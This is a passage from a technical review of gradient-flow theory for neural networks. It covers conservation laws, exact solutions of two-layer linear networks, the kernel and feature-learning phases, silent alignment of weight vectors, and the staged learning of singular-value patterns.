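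Many current language models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of columns in Q and K by an angle that depends on the distance between two positions. Tran and colleagues proved that this leaves only one query–key law for each pair of columns, which conserves the difference between the sums of their squared entries in Q and in K. For a head with 64 internal dimensions, the number of laws falls from 2,080 to 32. The rotations sit between Q and K, so a symmetry has to commute with them. The only symmetries left for each pair of columns are a rescaling, which gives a law, and a rotation, which gives none.

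The conservation laws of feed-forward layers depend just as strongly on the activation function. GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU, but Tran and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with either function have no conservation laws except constants. Doubling a unit's incoming weights does not exactly double its output under these functions, so no change in the outgoing weights can compensate. A theory that relies on the conserved imbalance of linear networks therefore loses its conserved quantities when the activation is GELU or SiLU. SwiGLU layers, which are common in recent language models, multiply a SiLU value by a second, linear function of the input. The linear factor allows rescaling, so each hidden unit has one law, which relates its outgoing weights to those of the linear factor. The weights inside the SiLU function appear in no law.

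A different kind of law comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output. Marcotte and colleagues showed in 2025 that, as a result, the weights leaving each input of a final classification layer have a constant sum, which gives one law per input. The same law holds in a mixture-of-experts layer for the weights that feed the softmax, which sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes. Tran and colleagues proved that these sums and the laws of the separate subnetworks form the complete list.

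### Deeper networks

A deep linear network has one conserved matrix for each hidden layer, built from the weights on either side of that layer. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* treats these laws as a standard part of the theory, but no paper cited here proves that they are the only ones when the network has more than two layers of weights. The cited papers also don't prove that the per-unit laws of deep ReLU networks are the only ones.

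The evidence that the known laws are complete in these cases is computational. In 2023, Marcotte and colleagues drew 50 random ReLU architectures and 50 random linear ones, with two to five layers and at most ten units per layer. For each, they computed the dimension of the space that the brackets generate, and it always matched the value expected if there are no other laws. This is good evidence for small networks of ordinary shape, but it does not exclude exceptions.

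For a deep linear network with L matrices of size n by n whose product has full rank, Nguyen and Montúfar proved that there are at most (L − 1) n² independent laws. With three 2-by-2 matrices, this bound is 8, while the known laws number at most 6. Their method for combining the layers' lists of laws into a complete list for the network fails here because the function of a deep linear network does not determine the functions of its layers. The method works for deep networks with power activation functions, provided the network's function determines the weights up to rescaling and finitely many alternatives. Nguyen and Montúfar know of no earlier complete list for a deep architecture.

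Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which add their output to their input, so that x becomes x + g(x). The added x does not depend on the weights, so it changes neither the gradients of the block's output with respect to the weights nor the conservation laws. In 2025 Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in stacks of such blocks built from ReLU layers or single-head attention without normalization, the laws that involve only one block's weights are exactly the laws of that block on its own. They also proved that in residual ReLU networks no law links the last weights of one block to the first weights of the next.

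Neither theorem excludes laws that involve all the weights of several blocks at once. Marcotte and colleagues looked for them numerically in networks with two blocks and found none when the input had more than one component.

With a single input component, however, extra laws do exist. Their example has four weights:

f(x) = z + s max(t z, 0), where z = x + u max(v x, 0)

Each block has its own conservation law, with u² − v² conserved in one and s² − t² in the other. If t, v and u have the same sign, the output is either x, which does not depend on the weights, or (1 + uv)(1 + st)x. All loss gradients for given weights then lie along a single line, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 independent laws, one more than the two from the separate blocks.

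## Any number of hidden units, one-dimensional inputs

A two-layer linear network with one input, one output and h hidden units has two weight vectors of length h, the incoming weights w and the outgoing weights u. It computes

f(x) = (u · w) x

The extra units add no new functions, since the scalar model already computes every multiple of x. But u and w can now point in different directions, so training can change the output by rotating them as well as by changing their lengths. Xu and Ziyin solved this model for every width and every starting point.

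The inputs may have many components, provided that they all lie on one line through the origin. Every input then has the form a n, where n is a fixed unit vector and a is a number, and the output depends on the matrix V only through w = V^T n. If the inputs are scaled so that the average of a² is 1, and s > 0 is the average of a y, then the loss is again ½ (s − u · w)² up to a constant. The dataset therefore acts like a single example with input 1 and target s.

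### Reduction to one unknown

Write m = u · w for the output at a = 1. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = (s − m) w
dw/dt = (s − m) u

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them. With p = (u + w)/2 and q = (u − w)/2,

dp/dt = (s − m) p
dq/dt = −(s − m) q

The factor s − m is the same for all hidden units, so every component of p grows by one common factor while every component of q shrinks by it. Let T be the integral of s − m from the start of training to time t. Then

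p = p₀ e^T and q = q₀ e^(−T)

where p₀ and q₀ are the starting values. If the network starts above its target, T is negative, and p shrinks while q grows.

Since u = p + q and w = p − q, the output is m = |p|² − |q|². Let P = |p₀|², Q = |q₀|² and g = e^(2T), which starts at 1. The output becomes m = P g − Q/g, and because dg/dt = 2g (s − m),

dg/dt = −2P g² + 2s g + 2Q

This is a Riccati equation with constant coefficients, like the one in the scalar model. Its right-hand side is zero at

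g₊ = (2s + R)/(4P) and g₋ = (2s − R)/(4P), with R = sqrt(4s² + 16PQ)

The ratio r = (g − g₊)/(g − g₋) decays as r(t) = r(0) e^(−Rt), starting from r(0) = (1 − g₊)/(1 − g₋), so

g(t) = (g₊ − r(t) g₋) / (1 − r(t))

and the weights are

u = √g p₀ + q₀/√g and w = √g p₀ − q₀/√g

Training ends at g = g₊. The width affects g only through P and Q, so a network with 10,000 hidden units is no harder to solve than one with two. With a single unit, 16PQ equals c², the square of the imbalance, and R is the rate from the scalar model. The main formula in Xu and Ziyin uses the smaller root with the opposite sign to its definition, but their appendix has the consistent version.

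The formula fails if P = 0, which requires w = −u in every unit. Gradient descent then converges to the origin, as in the scalar model.

The reduction to one unknown also works if each hidden unit raises its value to a power β. Xu and Ziyin derive a single differential equation for any β but find a readable closed formula only for β = 1.

### The conserved quantities

The network has 2h weights and only one moving number, so 2h − 1 independent quantities must stay constant:

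- the h products p_i q_i, each a quarter of the imbalance u_i² − w_i² of one hidden unit;
- the h − 1 ratios p_i/p_1, which stay constant because all components of p grow by the same factor.

The counting formula of Marcotte and colleagues gives the same number. The ratios p_i/p_j add no independent laws to the conserved matrix U^T U − V^T V. The matrix's entry for units i and j is 2(p_i q_j + p_j q_i), which gives the sum of p_i q_j and p_j q_i. Its diagonal entries give p_i q_i and p_j q_j, and multiplying these gives the product of the same two numbers. The sum and product determine the two numbers up to a swap, and dividing p_i q_j by p_j q_j gives p_i/p_j.

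Xu and Ziyin describe the exact solution of this model as previously unknown, which needs some qualification. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) traces exact solutions for structured starting weights back to work by Fukumizu in 1998. *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues, 2021) had already used the conserved matrix and Riccati equations to solve two-layer linear models without assuming small or balanced starting weights. Xu and Ziyin add a detailed account of how width, learning rates and output scale determine the training regime. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) studies the same model with finite steps, which shrink the imbalances.

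### The learning time

In practice the two layers may have different learning rates, η_u and η_w, and a fixed factor γ may multiply the output, so that f(x) = γ (u · w) x. The derivation still works with

p = (√η_w u + √η_u w)/2 and q = (√η_w u − √η_u w)/2

The ratio r now decays as e^(−2t/t_c), where the learning time t_c satisfies

1/t_c² = η_u η_w γ² s² + 4γ⁴ P Q

Xu and Ziyin write the exponent with 4t/t_c because their loss lacks the factor ½, and they define P and Q as averages over the hidden units, not sums.

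As in the scalar model, one term comes from the target and the other from the starting weights. The NTK shows why they appear together. At x = x' = 1 it equals

K = γ² (η_u |w|² + η_w |u|²) = 2 sqrt(η_u η_w γ² f² + 4γ⁴ P Q)

where f is the current output. A network whose output is still zero has only the part of K that its starting weights supply. The rest of K builds up as the output grows, and when f reaches s, K equals 2/t_c. If the starting weights supply nearly all of K from the beginning, the network learns at a nearly constant rate and is in the kernel regime. If they supply very little, the network has to build its own learning speed, and the size of the target determines how fast it becomes.

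Xu and Ziyin describe t_c as roughly the time that learning takes. This leaves out the plateau that small starting weights cause.

### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

The layer alignment

ζ = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

is 1 when the two weight vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Since u · w = ζ |u| |w|, the network can reach its target by changing the angle, the lengths or both. Xu and Ziyin distinguish three mechanisms: alignment, in which ζ rises; disalignment, in which ζ falls; and rescaling, in which the lengths change.

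They prove that ζ never reverses direction during training. Their proof differentiates ζ with respect to g and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. There is also a geometric argument. The vector u moves only along w, and w moves only along u. Moving one side of a parallelogram parallel to the other side does not change its area, so the area A of the parallelogram that u and w span is constant, whatever the learning rates. Because A² = |u|²|w|² − m²,

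ζ = m / sqrt(m² + A²)

For a fixed nonzero A, ζ increases with m. The output moves toward the target without overshooting, because its speed is K times the remaining error and K is positive. Throughout training, alignment therefore rises if the target is above the starting output and falls if it is below.

Xu and Ziyin state this condition as g₊ > 1, which holds exactly when γ (u₀ · w₀) < s, where u₀ and w₀ are the starting weights. The condition therefore does not depend on the learning rates. Both rates appear when g₊ > 1 is written out, and Xu and Ziyin conclude that bringing them closer together makes the layers more aligned, but P and Q also contain the rates, and these cancel. The final alignment does not depend on the learning rates either, because the area and the final value of m do not. The ratio of the rates does affect the final lengths, since the layer with the higher rate moves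 more.

With equal learning rates set to 1, the sum of the squared lengths is

|u|² + |w|² = 2 sqrt(m² + 4PQ)

and their difference is constant. Both vectors therefore lengthen as m moves away from zero and shorten as it moves towards zero. Alignment and disalignment always come with some rescaling. Rescaling happens alone only when A = 0, that is, when the layers start out parallel. This is always the case with a single hidden unit, so the scalar model can learn only by rescaling.

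Disalignment occurs, for example, when training starts from u = (2, 1) and w = (2, −1) with a target of 1. The initial output is 3, the angle between the vectors is 53 degrees, and A is 4. Gradient flow ends at u = (1.60, 1.25) and w = (1.60, −1.25), with an angle of 76 degrees. The alignment falls from 0.60 to 0.24, while the length of each vector falls only from 2.24 to 2.03, so most of the drop in output comes from the two vectors rotating apart.

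Xu and Ziyin argue that alignment is preferable because aligned layers need less total weight to produce the same output, and they suggest that the extra weight of misaligned layers may be a sign of overfitting. This cannot be tested in the model, because every perfect fit computes the same function on the line of inputs.

### A small start and a large start

Suppose the target, the learning rates and γ are all 1, and the two layers start out perpendicular and equally long. Then P = Q, the starting output is zero, and the final alignment is 1/sqrt(1 + 4PQ). In a network with 200 hidden units, P and Q are both 0.01 if the weights have a typical size of 0.01, and both 100 if the typical size is 1.

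| | P = Q = 0.01 | P = Q = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time t_c | 0.9998 | 0.0050 |
| Time to half the target | 2.29 | 0.0017 |
| Squared length of each layer, start → end | 0.02 → 1.0002 | 200 → 200.0025 |
| NTK, start → end | 0.04 → 2.0004 | 400 → 400.005 |
| Alignment, start → end | 0 → 0.9998 | 0 → 0.0050 |
| Angle between layers, start → end | 90° → 1.1° | 90° → 89.7° |

In the small run, the NTK grows fiftyfold and the layers become almost parallel. In the large run, the weights are so long that turning them by 0.3 degrees fits the target, and the NTK changes by about 0.001%. The final alignment equals t_c in both columns. More generally, for layers of equal length and equal learning rates, the square of the final alignment is the fraction of 1/t_c² that comes from the target.

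Most of the turning in the small run happens before the loss has fallen much. At t = 0.5, the alignment is 0.76 and the output is 0.023. By t = 1, the alignment is 0.96, the output is 0.069, and the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. The constant area explains this early turning. A is 0.02 here, so ζ passes 0.71 as soon as the output reaches 2% of the target.

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) found the same order of events, which it named silent alignment, in two-layer linear networks with white inputs and small starting weights. The weights align at about time 1/s, but the loss begins to fall only at about (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the size of the starting weights.

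### A criterion for the two phases

Xu and Ziyin study what happens as a network gets wider under a scaling, a rule for how γ, the learning rates and the variances of the starting weights change with the width. A scaling is usable only if t_c neither diverges nor vanishes as the width grows. The equations include the learning rates, so one unit of t corresponds to one step of gradient descent. The network therefore stays at its starting point if t_c diverges, and single steps overshoot and make training unstable if t_c shrinks to zero.

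Among usable scalings, Xu and Ziyin define the kernel phase as the case where the NTK stays constant during training in the limit, and they call every other case the feature-learning phase. In the formula for K, f² goes from f₀², the square of the starting output, to s² during training. K therefore stays constant if 4γ⁴PQ is much larger than both η_u η_w γ² f₀² and η_u η_w γ² s².

The condition on f₀ is equivalent to requiring P/Q to approach 1, because P − Q is proportional to f₀. The paper's criterion therefore requires that P/Q approach 1 and that the starting-weight term in 1/t_c² outgrow the target term.

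For independent random starting weights with variances σ_u² and σ_w², and the same learning rate η in both layers, P and Q are both close to ηh(σ_u² + σ_w²)/4 in a wide network. The square root of the ratio between the starting-weight term and the target term is then

ρ = γ h (σ_u² + σ_w²) / (2s)

The learning rate has dropped out. A scaling is in the kernel phase if ρ grows without limit, and in the feature-learning phase if ρ stays bounded. Four common scalings, with the input dimension fixed and s = 1, compare as follows:

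| Scaling | γ | σ_u² | σ_w² | ρ | Learning rate that keeps t_c finite | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/√h | 1 | 1 | √h | constant | kernel |
| Mean-field | 1/h | 1 | 1 | 1 | proportional to h | feature learning |
| Xavier | 1 | 1/h | 1/h | 1 | constant | feature learning |
| Kaiming | 1 | 1/h | 1 | (h + 1)/2 | proportional to 1/h | kernel |

Xavier and Kaiming are standard ways to choose starting weights. Kaiming sets a weight's variance by the number of connections entering the unit it feeds, while Xavier also counts the connections leaving that unit. As width grows at a constant learning rate, a mean-field network stops learning and a Kaiming network becomes unstable, so the last two columns assume an adjusted learning rate.

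Making the mean-field network wider does not strengthen its feature learning. If its starting output is zero, its NTK grows by a factor of √2 at every large width, and its final alignment is about 0.71. An NTK-scaled network with 10,000 hidden units has ρ = 100, so its NTK grows by 0.005% and its final alignment is 0.01.

Changing the learning rate and the output scale γ can move a network from one phase to the other under any of the four initialization schemes. Setting γ to 1/h and the learning rate proportional to h moves a Kaiming network into the feature-learning phase. Setting γ to h and the learning rate proportional to 1/h² moves a Xavier network into the kernel phase. Xu and Ziyin proved that a suitable learning rate and output scale exist for every choice of initial variances, and they report the same switching in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10.

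The formula for ρ also covers networks of fixed width. Ten hidden units with γ = 10 and starting variances of 1 give ρ = 100, the same as the NTK-scaled network with 10,000 units. Chizat and colleagues identified this effect of output scale. Simon and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that learns to imitate another. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its weights grow and turn towards those of the network it imitates. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, although the loss falls.

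Xu and Ziyin propose alignment as a test of the phase, arguing that it vanishes at infinite width if and only if the network is in the kernel phase. This holds when the two layers start with comparable sizes, but it can fail otherwise. For example, with γ = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_u² = 1/h², ρ is about h/2, so the network is in the kernel phase, but A is about 1 and the final alignment is about 0.71. The outgoing weights start so small that the slight change needed to fit the target turns them a long way. This rotation barely affects the NTK, which consists almost entirely of |w|². If the outgoing weights start at exactly zero, the layers are perfectly aligned from the first moment of training, however large ρ is.

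### What inputs on a line leave out

Alignment in this model is a relation between two layers, not a turning of hidden units towards useful input directions, since the data have only one direction. For any direction k perpendicular to n, the hidden values V^T k never change, because no training example has a component along k. A hidden unit that responds to an irrelevant input component will therefore respond to it just as strongly at the end of training as at the start.

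The output in such directions can still change because the outgoing weights move, so Xu and Ziyin's further claim that it stays constant is not correct in general. In the disalignment example, suppose a second input component, always zero in the data, feeds only the second hidden unit, with weight 1. The output for the input (0, 1) is the second entry of u, which drifts from 1 to 1.25 during training even though the data contain no information about this input.

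The slope of the network's function moves steadily from its starting value to the best fit on the training examples. If the true slope lies between these values, the test error, measured on new data from the same line, first falls and then rises. The test error falls throughout if the true slope lies beyond the best fit, and rises throughout if it lies beyond the starting value. Training and test error change on the same time scale, so the model cannot show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and starts to do well on new data much later.

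The model also cannot show a network learning several patterns one after another, because its data contain only one pattern. The reduction to one unknown fails with even a second output. With one input, two outputs and at least three hidden units, the counting formula for conservation laws leaves three quantities, instead of one, that change during training. Adding input directions increases that number, and Xu and Ziyin suspect that this shortage of conserved quantities may make a more general solution impossible.

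## One hidden unit, many inputs

The smallest network in which training can turn a hidden unit towards a useful input direction has one hidden unit and d input components:

f(x) = a w^T x

The vector w holds the d incoming weights, and a is the outgoing weight. The network computes the linear function with coefficients β = a w, and the direction of w determines which combination of input components the hidden unit responds to. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, worked out where training ends in this model for some starting points. Kunin and colleagues then solved for the whole training path with white inputs.

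### The conserved number

Let C be the average of x x^T, as before, and let b be the average of y x, a vector with d entries. The vector g = b − Cβ gives the direction in β in which the loss falls fastest, and it is zero at the best fit. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = w · g
dw/dt = a g

As in the scalar model, the imbalance of the hidden unit,

δ = a² − |w|²

stays constant, and by the counting formula of Marcotte and colleagues it is the only independent conservation law here. The network has d + 1 weights, so d numbers remain free to change. With a single input that left one number, which is why the scalar model was easy to solve.

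The surface on which δ is constant is a hyperboloid. If δ is positive, a² cannot fall below δ, so the surface consists of two separate bowls, one for positive a and one for negative a. If δ is negative and there are at least two inputs, the surface is connected, and a can change sign during training. If δ is zero, the surface is a double cone whose halves touch at the origin, a saddle point that no training run can pass through. In the scalar model, changing the sign of δ only swapped the roles of the two layers, but with more inputs the layers are no longer interchangeable because only w has a direction to learn.

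Azulay and colleagues describe a starting point by its scale, |a||w|, and its shape, (|a| − |w|)/(|a| + |w|). The shape is 0 for a balanced start and close to 1 when the outgoing weight is much larger. Their result for this model covers only δ ≥ 0, but δ can easily be negative. If every weight is random with the same variance σ², |w|² averages dσ² and a² averages σ², so δ averages −(d − 1)σ². Many standard schemes avoid this by giving the incoming weights a variance proportional to 1/d.

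If the two layers have different learning rates, the conserved quantity is instead η_w a² − η_a |w|², so raising the first layer's learning rate has much the same effect as increasing a. Both rates are 1 in what follows.

### An equation for the function alone

By the product rule, β changes at the rate a² g + (w · g) w, or

dβ/dt = M g, with M = a² I + w w^T

From here on, M stands for this d-by-d matrix, not the average of y x^T. M is a preconditioning matrix that stretches the downhill vector g by different amounts in different directions, and β moves along the result. The NTK is K(x, x') = x^T M x', so the network is in the kernel regime when M barely changes.

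The conserved number removes the weights from M. Since |β|² = a²|w|² and a² − |w|² = δ,

a² = (κ + δ)/2 and |w|² = (κ − δ)/2, with κ = sqrt(δ² + 4|β|²)

The vectors w and β lie on the same line, so w w^T = |w|² n n^T, where n = β/|β|. This gives

M = ½(κ + δ) I + ½(κ − δ) n n^T

The derivation holds for any input covariance, so two starting points with the same β and δ produce the same function at every later time. The formula fails only when β = 0, where n is undefined. A run with negative δ can pass through β = 0 when a changes sign.

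M multiplies the part of g along β by κ and the part perpendicular to β by ½(κ + δ), which is a². The first factor controls how fast β grows or shrinks, and the second controls how fast it changes direction. The ratio of the second factor to the first is close to 1 when δ ≫ |β|, ½ when δ = 0, and close to 0 when δ ≪ −|β|.

Azulay and colleagues state that at any fixed shape, a large enough scale leads to the kernel regime. By the formula, this holds in this model only if the function ends close to where it started, relative to its size. For example, a balanced run from |β| = 100 down to |β| = 1 shrinks M a hundredfold, even though it starts at a large scale.

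In wider networks, the function and the conserved quantities do not always determine M. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies when they do. It proves that they determine M in linear networks with "relaxed balanced" initializations, and that in some configurations no other initializations have this property. With a single hidden unit, they determine M for every value of δ.

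### Two moving numbers for white inputs

With white inputs C is the identity, b is the best-fitting coefficient vector β*, and g = β* − β. The equation for the incoming weights becomes

dw/dt = a β* − a² w

so w stays in the plane that contains its starting value and β*. The part of w perpendicular to β* keeps its direction and shrinks at the relative rate a². In this way training removes the hidden unit's response to irrelevant input components, which did not happen when all inputs lay on one line. The fixed direction accounts for d − 2 constants. They hold only because the data are white, so they are not conservation laws of the architecture, but they cut the number of moving quantities from d to two.

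Kunin and colleagues use the signed size of the function, μ = a|w|, and the cosine φ of the angle between w and β*. If s = |β*| is the length of the target, then

dμ/dt = κ (φ s − μ), with κ = sqrt(δ² + 4μ²)
dφ/dt = (a/|w|) s (1 − φ²), with a/|w| = 2μ/(κ − δ)

The first equation is the scalar model's, with the target s replaced by φ s, the part of the target that lies along w. The second equation shows that w turns fastest when a is large and w is short. It turns towards the target when a is positive and towards the opposite direction when a is negative, so the product a w ends up pointing towards the target in both cases.

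The two equations depend on each other, but the ratio ν = (w · β*)/a obeys an equation of its own,

dν/dt = s² − δν − ν²

This is another Riccati equation with constant coefficients. Its right-hand side is zero at

ν₊ = ½(−δ + R) and ν₋ = ½(−δ − R), with R = sqrt(δ² + 4s²)

and (ν − ν₊)/(ν − ν₋) decays as e^(−Rt). R is the same rate as in the scalar model. Once ν(t) is known, a follows from da/dt = a (ν + δ − a²), which becomes linear in the unknown 1/a². The conserved number then gives |w|, and ν gives φ.

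If a passes through zero, ν becomes infinite. Kunin and colleagues prove that at most one of a and w · β* crosses zero, and at most once, so the reciprocal of ν works when ν fails.

### Three kinds of start

Take the target β* = (1, 0) and start from β = (0.06, 0.08), a function of size 0.1 at 53 degrees to the target. Three networks can start with this same function and divide it differently between the layers. With δ = 10, a is 3.16 and |w| is 0.032. With δ = 0, both are 0.316. With δ = −10, the two values from the first network change places. The exact solutions give the following values of size μ and cosine φ:

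| Time t | δ = 10: μ, φ | δ = 0: μ, φ | δ = −10: μ, φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.77, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 |

When δ is large and positive, the first layer learns faster, and Kunin and colleagues call this start "upstream". M stays close to δ I, so β moves in a nearly straight line from its start to the target, as in ordinary linear regression sped up by a factor of δ. The kernel distance S between the start and the end of the run is about 0.00001, so the run is firmly in the kernel regime even though the starting function is small.

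Yet the hidden unit's incoming weights have turned by 53 degrees and grown tenfold, and the unit now responds only to the useful component. This barely affects the NTK, because w w^T adds at most 0.1 to a matrix that starts with 10 on its diagonal. In ReLU networks, the same turning also changes which inputs activate a unit, so an upstream start can speed up feature learning. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that the relative scale of a unit's weights can also determine which units learn a feature.

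With a balanced start (δ = 0), M = |β| (I + n n^T), so M changes both when the function grows and when it turns. In the run above, M grows tenfold and S ends at 0.13. The direction is nearly right by t = 1, when the function has reached only a third of its final size.

**Large negative δ.** This is a "downstream" start, in which the outgoing weight learns faster. The size μ moves towards φ s within a time of order 1/|δ|, while w hardly turns. The network has then found the best fit available with its current feature. In the example, the loss falls from 0.445 to 0.31 by t = 0.5. What remains is mostly error in the direction, and w corrects this slowly. With μ close to φ s, the second equation becomes approximately

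dφ/dt = (s²/|δ|) φ (1 − φ²)

The tangent of the angle between w and β* then shrinks as e^(−s²t/|δ|), so alignment takes ten times as long if |δ| is ten times larger.

Kunin and colleagues describe this as an initially lazy phase followed by a delayed rich phase. S is only 0.01 at t = 2, so anyone measuring it then would place the run in the kernel regime. By the end, S has reached 0.63, far above the value for the balanced run. It grows this much because M is close to |δ| n n^T, which responds almost only to changes along one direction, and that direction turns by 53 degrees. In the balanced run, the term |β| I reduces the effect of the same turn.

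Kunin and colleagues separate the two sources of change in M. A change in the size of β enters with the factor 2|β|/κ, and a change in its direction enters with the factor ½(κ − δ), which equals |w|². Both factors are small when δ is large and positive, and only the direction factor is large when δ is large and negative.

The sign of δ also affects what happens when w starts out pointing away from the target. Suppose a is positive and φ is −0.6. If δ ≥ 0, a cannot change sign, so w has to turn through 127 degrees. In a strongly downstream run, a quickly becomes negative instead, and w turns only 53 degrees, to line up with −β*. For negative δ, Kunin and colleagues found that a ends up positive exactly when

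w₀ · β* > −½ a₀ (δ + R)

where a₀ and w₀ are the starting weights. A run that starts exactly on the boundary converges to a saddle point, with a = 0 and w perpendicular to the target.

### Alignment before growth

Small balanced starts separate turning and growing most clearly. For δ = 0 and positive a, the ratio a/|w| is always 1, and the equation for φ no longer contains μ:

dφ/dt = s (1 − φ²)

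If w starts perpendicular to the target, the solution is φ = tanh(st). Inserting this into the equation for μ gives

μ(t) = s cosh²(st) / (s/μ₀ + st + ½ sinh(2st))

where μ₀ is the starting size. The version of this formula in the appendix of Kunin and colleagues lacks the factors of s and is correct only for a target of length 1.

For s = 1 and μ₀ = 0.001 the run goes as follows:

| Time t | Cosine φ | Size μ | Loss |
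|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.092 | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.426 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.012 |

At t = 2 the cosine is 96% of its maximum, but the function has only 1.4% of its final size and the loss has fallen by less than 3%. The direction of w depends on the relative sizes of its components, and these change at a speed that does not depend on how small the weights are. The size has to grow by a factor of a thousand, and it does so exponentially. It reaches half the target at approximately

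t = ln(4s/μ₀) / (2s)

which is 4.15 here. Starting from μ₀ = 0.000001 would delay this to 7.60 and leave the alignment times unchanged. With smaller starting weights, the turning therefore takes up an ever smaller part of the plateau.

This is the simplest case of silent alignment. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* traced the effect in the NTK, which develops an extra term along the target direction while the weights are still tiny and afterwards only grows in overall scale. In the single-unit model, n turns first and the factor |β| in M grows later. Once n has settled, the kernel is twice as large along the target as in any perpendicular direction. If we take σ² to be a₀² = μ₀, the exact half-way time is about half the paper's rough estimate of when visible learning starts, (1/s) ln(s/σ²).

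Silent alignment implies that a network can learn features and still end up equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that fits data with a fixed kernel. Suppose the NTK takes its final form, K∞, while the network's output is still close to zero, and from then on equals K∞ times a growing number. The output then changes as it would under the fixed kernel K∞, but at a varying speed, so it ends at the same function. Unlike in the kernel regime, training has shaped K∞ to the task. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* proved this equivalence up to an error that shrinks to zero as the starting weights do, assuming that the NTK evolves in these two stages.

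In linear networks with three or more layers of weights, alignment and the fall in loss are less cleanly separated, because the alignment time also grows as the starting weights shrink, in the same proportion as the time at which the loss falls. Alignment still came first in simulations.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* concludes from an analysis of wider networks that the loss alone is "a poor clock" for feature learning. The single-unit model supports this conclusion. In the balanced run, most of the turning happens before the loss moves, while in the downstream run, most of it happens after the loss has dropped quickly and begun to level off.

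When the inputs are correlated, w still turns early in training, but towards b = Cβ* instead of β*. While the weights are small, the term Cβ is negligible, and gradient flow is approximately da/dt = w · b and dw/dt = a b. The covariance affects these equations only through b, which is why *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* predicts early alignment for non-white inputs too. If two inputs have variance 1, their product averages 0.6, and the target is β* = (1, 0), then b = (1, 0.6), so during the plateau w approaches a direction 31 degrees away from β*. It can correct this only once the function has grown large enough for Cβ to matter, and by then the loss is falling. The NTK therefore changes direction and scale at the same time, so the alignment is no longer silent. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* reports the same weakening in a small ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10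 images. The closer the images were to white, the better the final NTK reproduced the network's predictions.

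## Many hidden units, many uncorrelated inputs

A single hidden unit can respond to only one combination of its inputs. A network with several hidden units and several outputs can learn several combinations, and a solution then has to describe how they share the hidden layer and in what order they appear. The inputs in this section are white, and M again stands for the average of y x^T, so gradient flow gives

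dU/dt = (M − U V^T) V
dV/dt = (M − U V^T)^T U

### Learning in stages

Saxe and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition of M, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

M = s_1 l_1 r_1^T + s_2 l_2 r_2^T + …

The r_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in input space, and the l_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in output space. The singular value s_i is positive and measures how far the target moves along l_i when the input moves one unit along r_i.

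Suppose the targets are y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 and y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2. Then M = [2, 1; 1, 2], which has singular value 3 for the direction (1, 1) and singular value 1 for the direction (1, −1). The strong pattern is the sum of the two inputs, and the weak pattern is their difference.

Now let the starting weights give each pattern its own combination e_i of hidden units, with all the e_i of length 1 and perpendicular to one another:

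U = a_1 l_1 e_1^T + a_2 l_2 e_2^T + …
V = b_1 r_1 e_1^T + b_2 r_2 e_2^T + …

All products between different patterns vanish from the equations, which leaves

da_i/dt = b_i (s_i − a_i b_i)
db_i/dt = a_i (s_i − a_i b_i)

This is the scalar model with target s_i. The network behaves like a set of independent scalar models, one for each pattern, and the scalar solution gives the strength m_i = a_i b_i of each pattern at every time. If both patterns in the example start balanced with strength 0.001, training goes as follows:

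| Time t | Strong pattern (target 3) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.996 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.007 | 3.989 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

The strong pattern reaches half its target at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45. At t = 2, the network's matrix is [1.50, 1.45; 1.45, 1.50], so both outputs are close to 1.5 (x_1 + x_2). By then the network responds correctly to the sum of the inputs but hardly at all to their difference, which it learns later.

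A one-layer model on the same data shows no such order, because it gets halfway to weak and strong targets at the same time.

As in the scalar model, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the rises, so they separate the stages more clearly. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the half-times are 2.49 and 6.91, and the loss curve looks like a staircase.

If the network has fewer hidden units than M has patterns, it learns only the strongest patterns. Saxe and colleagues point out that every other fixed point of the flow is unstable.

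### Semantic development

Children tend to learn broad distinctions between things before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce this progression, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli developed the idea in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019).

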